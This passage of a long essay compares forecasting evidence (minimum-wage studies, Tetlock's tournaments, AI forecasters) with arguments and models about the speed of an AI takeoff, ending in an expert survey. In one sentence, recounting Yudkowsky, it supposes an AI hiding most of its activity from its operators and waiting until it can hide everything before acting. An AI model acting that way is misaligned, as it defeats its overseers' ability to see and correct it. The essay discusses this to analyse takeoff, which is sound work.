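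The teams disagree about prices too. Reich's team collected menu prices from the delivery service DoorDash and found a rise of 1.5 percent. Reich thinks this makes sense because labour is about 30 percent of a restaurant's costs, so an 11 percent pay rise adds roughly 3 percent to costs, and customers pay half of that. In *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2026) used official price indices for four metropolitan areas and found a rise of 3.3 to 3.6 percent. These indices cover all restaurant food, including at places exempt from the law, so they would be expected to rise less than prices at the chains. Clemens's team suggests that full-service restaurants raised their prices as well.

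This dispute is fairly narrow by the standards of earlier forecasts. Someone who applied the German forecasters' formula to California in 2023, assuming that everyone's pay would rise from $16 to $20, would have predicted the loss of about 77,000 of 500,000 jobs, or 15 percent. Clemens's team estimated a loss of about 18,000 in its first paper, and Reich's team estimated none. Most of the formula's error would have come from overestimating the rise in pay. With the correct figure of about 8 percent, it would have predicted a loss of 28,000 jobs, which is too high but not absurd.

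Even by the two-year estimate from Clemens's team, fast-food workers are better off as a group. If pay rises by 8 percent and 3.5 percent of jobs disappear, total earnings rise by about 4 percent. Workers who lose their jobs are worse off, and a legislator might reasonably care whether their number is 18,000 or zero.

### From past rises to the next one

Studies of past rises can be informative but of little help in predicting the effects of the next one. Dube also estimated the own-wage elasticity for 27 state rises since 2010, and the median was −0.02. For a 7 percent increase in fast-food pay, that implies a loss of 0.14 percent of jobs. The median published estimate, −0.13, implies a loss of 0.9 percent. Both forecasts are within a percentage point of Dube's preferred estimate for California, but they understate the loss by about 3 points if Clemens's team is right. The median of −0.02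 fits Dube's California result best, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Dube chose the methods for both.

The estimated effects of the 27 rises also varied widely. According to Altiorem, the middle half of the elasticities ran from −0.34 to +1.25. At California's 7 percent, that is anything from a loss of 2.4 percent of jobs to a gain of nearly 9 percent. Much of the spread must be noise. If a state's minimum raises average pay by only 2 percent and the estimate of employment is off by 2 percent, the elasticity is off by 1. A forecaster can't tell how much of the remaining spread reflects real differences between states, and so can't say how far the next rise's elasticity is likely to be from the median.

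Researchers have studied this problem more thoroughly in development economics. Vivalt (2020) compared the results of 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme, such as cash transfers to poor families, and found that effects varied a great deal between settings. Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities. *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, reports Vivalt's finding that someone who used one study to predict the result of a similar one would get the direction right 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, and would typically misjudge the size by 249 percent.

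An average of earlier studies is a better guide than any one of them. In the 2026 paper on AI forecasts of trials, Vivalt used the older data to predict each study's result from a weighted average of the others. Across 47 combinations of programme and outcome, the median error was 0.093 standard deviations and the mean was 0.170. A typical error was therefore about as large as the effects of many policies. The most useful single characteristic of the studies explained only about 10 percent of the variation between them at the median.

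The 0.093 SD figure shows that a forecaster can have a large collection of past results and still be unsure about the next one. It doesn't estimate how far a minimum-wage forecast will miss, because minimum-wage rises are probably more alike than development programmes, and the own-wage elasticity already adjusts for how much each rise increased pay.

The evidence on ordinary rises has ruled out many possible effects on jobs. If a new minimum raises low-paid workers' pay by 10 percent, most of these estimates imply something between a loss of 4 or 5 percent of their jobs and a small gain. The main exception is Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's restaurant results, which imply a loss of more than 10 percent on City Journal's reading. The German forecasters' elasticity implies a loss of about 7 percent. The remaining range includes zero, and after three decades of work Neumark and Dube still disagree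 about whether the effect is positive or negative.

Past rises are weaker evidence about unusually large ones. Studies of state laws had covered minimums only up to 0.59 times the median wage when Godøy and Reich (2019) examined a proposal for a $15 federal minimum in *Minimum Wage Effects in Low-Wage Areas*. They looked at low-wage counties and similar small areas, where the ratio already reached 0.82, and detected no job losses. The other main evidence comes from California's fast-food minimum, at 0.77, but that ratio overstates how drastic the law was because many chains already paid well above the old minimum. The study that followed Clemens and Strain's plan found that larger rises cut hours when smaller ones did not, which is a reason for caution. In Mississippi, the $15 federal minimum would have reached a ratio of 0.85, higher than any that Godøy and Reich could study.

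## Forecasting tournaments and long-range predictions

Economists who forecast the effect of a minimum-wage rise can look up earlier rises. Forecasts of whether a government will fall or a country will build nuclear weapons have fewer close precedents, and it may take years to learn whether they were right. In both respects, they resemble forecasts of AI takeoff more than predictions of trial results do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has collected and scored political forecasts like these since the 1980s.

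### Tetlock's experts

For *Expert Political Judgment*, published in 2005, Tetlock recruited 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They had more than 12 years of experience on average, according to *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019). Over 20 years, they gave him 82,361 probability estimates, which amount to about 28,000 predictions because most questions had three possible outcomes. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives an example in which an expert divides ten points among economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, and above 3.25 percent.

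Gardner and Tetlock (2011) report in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing. A rule that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the experts, and formal statistical models did best. Specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields.

The experts did beat chance. People often retell the result as proof that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, and Tetlock has since rightly objected that his data never showed that. But losing to the simple rule is more damaging, since anyone can apply that rule without expertise.

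Some experts did better than others, and the difference had little to do with their qualifications, politics or access to secret information. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs" from "foxes", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many ideas and sources, and were more likely to say "maybe". The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the simple rule, while the hedgehogs did worse than random guessing.

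Part of the foxes' advantage may have come from caution. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose two experts each pick the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, but one always claims to be 100 percent sure and the other 80 percent sure. The first expert's average score is 0.20 and the second's is 0.16, because the second, who knows no more about the world, has a better idea of how often their own answers are wrong.

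### Forecasters who are consistently good

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament in which five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives the example of whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 percent, so nobody could do well by predicting the obvious.

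The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won and identified a group of exceptionally accurate people, whom it called superforecasters. In a 2015 study, Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In a later tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

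Most questions in the IARPA tournament were about events less than a year away. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, quotes unpublished tournament results for forecasts made about 375 days before a question closed. At that distance, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Superforecasters' accuracy might therefore decline slowly over longer periods, but the tournament did not test this.

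### Social scientists in the pandemic

In *Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked teams of researchers to forecast trends in subjects they study, including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias in the United States during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams received about three years of past figures and made predictions for each month of the following year. In the first tournament, 86 teams made 359 forecasts. Six months later, 120 teams made 546, some of which updated earlier forecasts using new data.

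On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models. One model predicted the historical average, another predicted the latest value (a random walk), and a third extended a straight line through the data. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that the scientists did worse than the average of these models on nine of the 12 topics in the first tournament and eight in the second. The scientists also did not beat the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

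Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple, combined several disciplines or included someone who had published on the topic. Confidence in their expertise did not help. The benefit of having published on the topic conflicts with DellaVigna and Vivalt's finding that specialists forecast study results no better than other academics. One possible reason for the difference is that someone who works with a data series knows how much it normally moves, which matters more for forecasting the series than for guessing the effect of a new treatment.

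The teams that did best in the first tournament usually didn't lead the second, so the tournaments revealed no equivalent of superforecasters. But the first-round teams averaged only about four forecasts each, too few to separate skill from luck. About 80 percent of participants had never taken part in forecasting before, and the pandemic made it hard for them to forecast well, though the simple models were forecasting the same period.

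These results count against the claim that direct evidence makes expert prediction good. The scientists had such evidence, and many would have predicted better by extrapolating from it mechanically. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum (2023) point out in *The limits of expert judgment* that the scientists were at least less sure of themselves than the public was.

### Beyond five years

The accuracy of Tetlock's experts fell less at longer range than he suggested when he wrote that it fell towards chance about five years ahead. On questions one or two years ahead, the experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by roughly 15 percentage points, and on longer questions, mostly three to five years ahead, by about 16. Their forecasts explained about 16 percent of the variation in outcomes at the shorter range and 13 percent at the longer.

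Few studies look further ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for records of forecasts made at least ten years in advance and found that he could learn very little from most of them. Many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast put the arrival of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 was specific enough to check.

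Even among the forecasts that weren't vague, most came without probabilities, so researchers can't tell a forecaster who was nearly certain from one who was guessing. They also need to compare forecasts against a simple rule, since a forecaster can build a good record by making easy predictions, such as that the population will grow.

Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, but its scoring method could mark a fairly accurate forecast wrong. A 1978 forecast, for example, predicted that 55.2 percent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5 percent, which seems reasonably close. The study treated the forecast as a prediction of when employment would first reach that level, and marked it wrong because employment had already reached 55 percent in 1985. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the study.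 He found no large, varied collection of long-range forecasts that avoided all such problems, so the historical record can't show whether long-range forecasting generally works.

The best newer evidence comes from old forecasts that Tetlock could finally score in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions.

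The table gives average Brier scores. The third column shows the score from using the true overall frequency of change as the forecast for every case. No forecaster could have known that frequency at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | True frequency for every case | Other forecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
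| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In 25-year forecasts of whether a country would acquire nuclear weapons, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent in cases where it did and 9 percent in cases where it did not. The other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Specialists in border conflicts had no such advantage over everyone else.

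The nuclear result is impressive but rests on little data. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and the same event often counts several times because it falls within more than one forecast period. Only 15 nuclear specialists took part across the two years. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, so more careful work might have produced better scores.

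The specialists probably did well because a country has to take known steps to build a nuclear bomb, and outsiders can observe some of them. Forecasters have no comparable engineering knowledge to help them predict when a border will change. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgements, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its survival, and whether alliances or sanctions could dissuade it.

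If an event has a 20 percent chance in any five-year period, and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Forecasters tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew, although the nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. A smaller increase can be right if the risk will fall, but the forecaster needs a reason to expect that.

A good record on ordinary questions may be weak evidence of skill at predicting rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 percent on average, compared with 18 percent among the others. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. One outcome can't show whose probability was closer to the truth. Likewise, a slow AI takeoff wouldn't show whether someone was right to give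 a very fast one a 10 percent chance.

### AI forecasters

In 2026, AI systems became about as good as the best human forecasters on the questions that tournaments usually ask. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench combines questions about data series, such as share prices, with questions from prediction markets and similar platforms. On the questions from markets and similar platforms, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

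Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had last answered questions for the benchmark in 2024, largely working alone, while the AI systems kept improving. The market questions are also a problem, because the forecasters could see the market's price. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that no forecaster on the benchmark had reliably beaten the price it was shown. Humans and AI systems may look alike on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

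Other contests avoid the problem of an old human baseline and give similar results. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. In September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to humans and machines.

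None of this tests forecasts over many years. The Metaculus Cup lasts four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench's resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast those events.

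AI systems may also be weaker at conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Minimum-wage forecasts are conditional, and forecasters also have to separate the law's effect from everything else that affects jobs.

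The institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to test how well AI systems predict the effects of a change. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Vivalt's results give some reason for optimism about forecasting, at least for trials.

### Horizon, base rates and wording

The number of years ahead is a poor guide to a forecast's accuracy. Nuclear specialists forecasting 25 years ahead scored 0.05, slightly better than the 0.06 scored by border specialists forecasting about equally rare events five years ahead. So a forecast about the 2040s isn't necessarily less accurate than one about next year's election, and the subject of a forecast matters as much as the number of years ahead.

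Most minimum-wage forecasts cover only the next few years, a range over which forecasters in tournaments have shown some skill. Economists can also start from a base rate (how often or how strongly something has happened in similar cases), which past own-wage elasticities provide. The Forecasting Collaborative's results suggest that economists should depart from these elasticities only for a good reason. Knabe and colleagues' forecast for Germany illustrates the risk of taking the starting figure from something other than minimum-wage studies.

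Takeoff has no base rate of its own, which also weakens the case for relying on AI forecasters to answer the question. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), their main advantage over people is that they can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates and detailed analysis. Forecasters can extend existing trends in AI, but much of their disagreement is about whether those trends will hold during takeoff. AI may even be a field where hedgehogs do well. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters who started from base rates have underestimated AI progress and might have done better with a big idea such as scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more computing power and data.

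The nuclear forecasts show that experts can sometimes predict an event that has few past cases. Only a handful of countries had built the bomb, but specialists could judge which would be next because they knew what a country needed to build one and could watch for it. Takeoff forecasters would be in a similar position if they knew which measurements indicate that takeoff is coming and how fast it will be. They have candidates, such as how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves, but nobody has observed a takeoff to test them against.

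Wording is the easiest of these problems to fix. "Will takeoff be fast?" is too vague to score, as were the 1964 prediction of reliable weather forecasts and the phrase "noticeably harder" in the American panel's question about a $9 minimum wage. A tournament can instead ask forecasters how many months will separate two measurable milestones. The difficulty is choosing milestones that people will still care about when the time comes. Muehlhauser found that in grantmaking, the factors that matter most to a decision are often the hardest to state precisely.

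## Models and arguments about takeoff speed

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so people who forecast its speed have to rely on indirect evidence. Older arguments draw on human evolution, economic history and earlier technologies. Newer ones use equations, with numbers taken from data on AI research to date.

### Measures of speed

Christiano measures takeoff by economic output and calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Even his slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

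Other people measure the time between two levels of AI ability. AI Impacts quotes the scale in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, on which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff lasting 18 months could be fast on Christiano's scale and moderate on Bostrom's.

Recent papers often estimate how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, would fit into one. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software. They guess that such a period would have about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

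These measures can give different results for the same events. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could get much better at narrow tasks, such as making AI training more efficient, without improving as quickly at the broader work that drives the economy. Ten years' worth of software progress might then happen in one year while economic growth hardly changed.

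### The argument about sudden jumps

The best-known arguments about takeoff were made between 2008 and 2021, before AI systems did much AI research themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, expected a sudden jump. His main example was that chimpanzees have had far less than 10 percent of our impact on the world, even though he estimated that their brains have at least 95 percent of the machinery of ours. Evolution shaped our ancestors' brains for chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, yet much the same brains could later build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky concluded that a small change in a mind's design can greatly increase its general ability, and that AI developers might stumble on such a change. The AI could then work on its own code, which humans can't do with their brains, and pull further ahead.

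Yudkowsky drew a similar lesson from technology. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, combined mostly existing methods but did far better than earlier trends suggested. He could not think of an earlier company that had 95 percent of Amazon's ideas and reached 10 percent of its value. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its usual rate until very powerful AI arrived, so economic statistics would give no warning.

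Robin Hanson argued against him in 2008, mainly from economic history. Hanson's essay *Economics of the Singularity*, from the same year, treats farming and industry as the two great accelerations in human history. The world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Hanson therefore accepted that growth could become very fast, but he rejected the idea that a single small group would cause it. Improvements in farming and industry came in many small pieces that other people copied, and he expected the same of AI. He also thought humans had outdone chimpanzees largely because they could copy and build on one another's discoveries.

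Christiano argued for the gradual view in 2018 and answered the point about chimpanzees differently. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that an ability that is not being selected for can change abruptly. AI companies are trying to make AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to improve more steadily. He also argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy. He guessed that AI capable of producing 50 percent annual growth would arrive years before AI capable of producing 100 percent. On this view, AI changes the world earlier than Yudkowsky expected, because weaker systems change it too.

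Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that people can always find a precursor if they look hard enough, but that the precursor may have had almost none of the later system's effect. For example, an AI that can hide only 95 percent of its activity from its operators has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts. He thought Christiano was treating smooth progress as the default and then explaining away the one case that contradicted it.

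This complaint has some merit. If Christiano is right about evolution, the chimpanzee case is a weak reason to expect a jump, but that doesn't make it evidence for smooth progress. The case is also limited support for Yudkowsky's view, because one species' history can show that a jump is possible but not how likely it is. Christiano relied partly on trained intuition to answer the chimpanzee question, and nobody can rerun evolution to check it.

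Yudkowsky and Christiano have since qualified their views. By 2021 Yudkowsky accepted that modern machine learning was reaching many abilities somewhat more gradually than evolution had, though he still expected developers to find something deeper and more general. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The two also agreed on a bet about AI and mathematics. Hanson has largely kept to his position.

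If takeoff is close, there now seems to be little time left for Christiano's four-year doubling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. If the economy doubled in a year soon afterwards, a slow takeoff would require a four-year doubling to be starting about now. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

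### A model of AI doing AI research

Newer work examines whether AI that does AI research would keep speeding up its own progress or run out of easy improvements. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers, or two months' work, double the efficiency of AI software. Each AI researcher then needs half as much computing power, so the same computers can run two of them. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

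But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the two researchers need three papers for the next doubling, which they finish in a month and a half. Every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times for all the doublings add up to eight months, at which point software efficiency would in theory be infinite.

The difference between these cases comes from r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is software efficiency and C is all the research done so far, then:

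S is proportional to C^r

If the hardware stays the same and AI does all the research, the amount of new research each month is proportional to S. Doubling S requires C to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Twice as much AI labour is available to do it, so:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

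If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and the first ten together take about 6.3 times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 1.19 times as long as the one before, and the first ten together take about 24.6 times as long as the first. The figures in the table are for a first doubling that takes a month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
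|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24.6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 4.0 | 0.59 | 2.5 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, but the slowdown can take a while to matter. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency has been doubling about every six months. At that pace, ten doublings would take about five years. With r at 0.8, they would take about two years, and even the tenth would take less than the current six months or so.

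The starting speed is also a guess. Eth and Davidson suggest that the doubling time might fall to "a month or two" once AI can do all AI research. Starting from two months instead of one would double all the times in the last column.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r during a takeoff, so researchers estimate it from the work of human researchers. If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, Eth and Davidson cite a study of algorithms of all kinds, in which efficiency on problems with large amounts of data typically improved by 28 percent a year. They estimate that the relevant workforce grew by about 7 percent a year, which gives an r of about 4, a figure they put little trust in.

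The data on image recognition are better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how quickly the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard had fallen, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

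Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures leave out. They thought improvements made after an AI model's main training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new kinds of abilities could plausibly double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, whereas the takeoff model holds computing power fixed. These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the estimate about as much as the data do.

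In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The 90 percent range for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2, while the ranges for the other two fields included values below 1.

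Counting papers misses much of the work that companies do, and language-model researchers also borrow ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of language-model training roughly tripled. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort, these figures give an r of just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues also get about 1, by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

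This method depends on software progress having been steady, which may no longer be true. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined.

The agreement between the estimates is less impressive than it seems, because they share data and people. Eth and Davidson relied on Epoch AI's figures, and Ho and Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, took their figures from Ho and Whitfill.

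Two models can also have the same r and give different dates. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation, if the first doubling takes four and a half months and nothing else slows progress. Their average figures imply an r of about 1.4, for which the simpler model above gives about 23 months. Their estimate is shorter because their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the immediate rate of progress by about 2.6. Economists usually assume that the rate less than doubles, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

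### What could slow the loop

Scarce computing power may be the biggest problem for the model. AI researchers need computers for their experiments as well as for running the AI, and a software-only takeoff would multiply the researchers without adding any computers. In one version, Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, so doubling labour alone raises research effort by only 26 percent. This divides r by three, which puts all their central estimates of r below 1. An r of 1.9 becomes 0.63, and if the first doubling still takes a month, ten doublings take about nine years instead of three and a half months.

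The effect could be smaller if extra thought can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence of this in data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. One version of their analysis suggests that research labour can largely make up for scarce computing power, but another suggests it can't. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models.

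Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage of computing power. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power, so AI researchers might learn a lot from small experiments. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But it does the same for training the largest models. If developers respond by training even larger ones, experiments that have to keep up with them won't need any less computing power than before.

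Past progress may also have depended on growth in computing power, which counts of researchers don't measure. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If researchers found improvements like this only because their computing power kept growing, historical estimates of r are too high for a takeoff on fixed hardware.

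Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more, and a new generation of AI can't help design the next until it has been trained. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train models faster. After a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model in a third of the time and still use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more capable.

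Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that if every trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvement on each trip. In Eth and Davidson's example of an imaginary researcher, progress becomes infinite in eight months only because the later doublings take almost no time. Ord thinks it more plausible that the loop speeds up until it reaches its minimum time, growth is then exponential and very fast, and growth finally levels off as improvements run out.

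Ord also objects to the standard equation, which makes the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level. This form is convenient, but many others are possible. If each researcher's contribution instead grew with the logarithm of the number of researchers, progress would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite. It is hard to tell these equations apart using past data, because they differ mainly at levels that AI hasn't reached.

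The model includes diminishing returns in r but treats r as constant. In reality, r must eventually fall, because there must be some limit to what software can do on a given set of computers. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably well above human ability, since humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. Their argument is a reason to expect room for improvement, but it doesn't establish how many doublings there are before r drops below 1.

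### Measured and guessed inputs

Cunningham and colleagues list what is known about the inputs to their own model, which is more general than the one above.

| Input | Evidence |
|---|---|
| How AI ability rises with computing power | Data on many models, but few figures on computing power since 2024 |
| Growth of software efficiency | Estimates for language models from about threefold to tenfold a year |
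| Growth of staff and computing power at AI companies | Rough estimates |
| Whether labour can replace computing power in research | Inconclusive |
| Spending on running AI for research | Almost no public data |
| Extra research effort from a more capable AI | Almost no evidence |

The last input is crucial. The Cunningham team measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The team calculates that AI progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is roughly 9 percent a point, below the 15 percent needed, and the team thinks the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

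The 15 percent threshold assumes that software efficiency triples every year. If it instead grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7 percent. A gain of 9 percent a point would then be enough. But if AI had actually only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain would be about 4 percent a point, too little at either growth rate. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the effect of AI ability on the rate of software progress the most uncertain relationship in the model and says that a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

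The German job-loss forecasts also depended on a guessed number, the elasticity, which could change the predicted loss more than sixfold. Lowering r from 2 to 0.5, the range Eth and Davidson give for fixed hardware, makes ten doublings take about 300 times as long. The longest time, 85 years, isn't a realistic forecast, because companies would keep buying better computers. But over a few years the model is still compatible with anything from an enormous acceleration to a brief burst of progress that fades.

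Research could reduce some of this uncertainty before a takeoff. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress, which would test whether labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper version that relies on expert forecasts, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

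## What surveys of experts say about the speed of AI progress

Survey researchers ask specialists what they expect instead of using takeoff models, which rely on guessed inputs. They mostly ask how capable AI will be by a certain year, which isn't quite the same as takeoff speed.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same panel about AI roughly once a month. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post for this Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Just over half of the computer scientists are professors, and about a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part.

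The first round described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. The institute used much the same scenarios in a later study of economists, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which summarises them like this:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated labs make rapid advances in solar cells | Years of research take months or even days |
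| Freelance software jobs | Half of those that take a person a day | Almost all of those that take five days | AI better than every freelance engineer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |

An ability counts if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people, even if regulation or habit stops anyone from using AI for it. On average, the LEAP experts expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to reality, and 28 percent to say the slow scenario was.

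### What the 23 percent means

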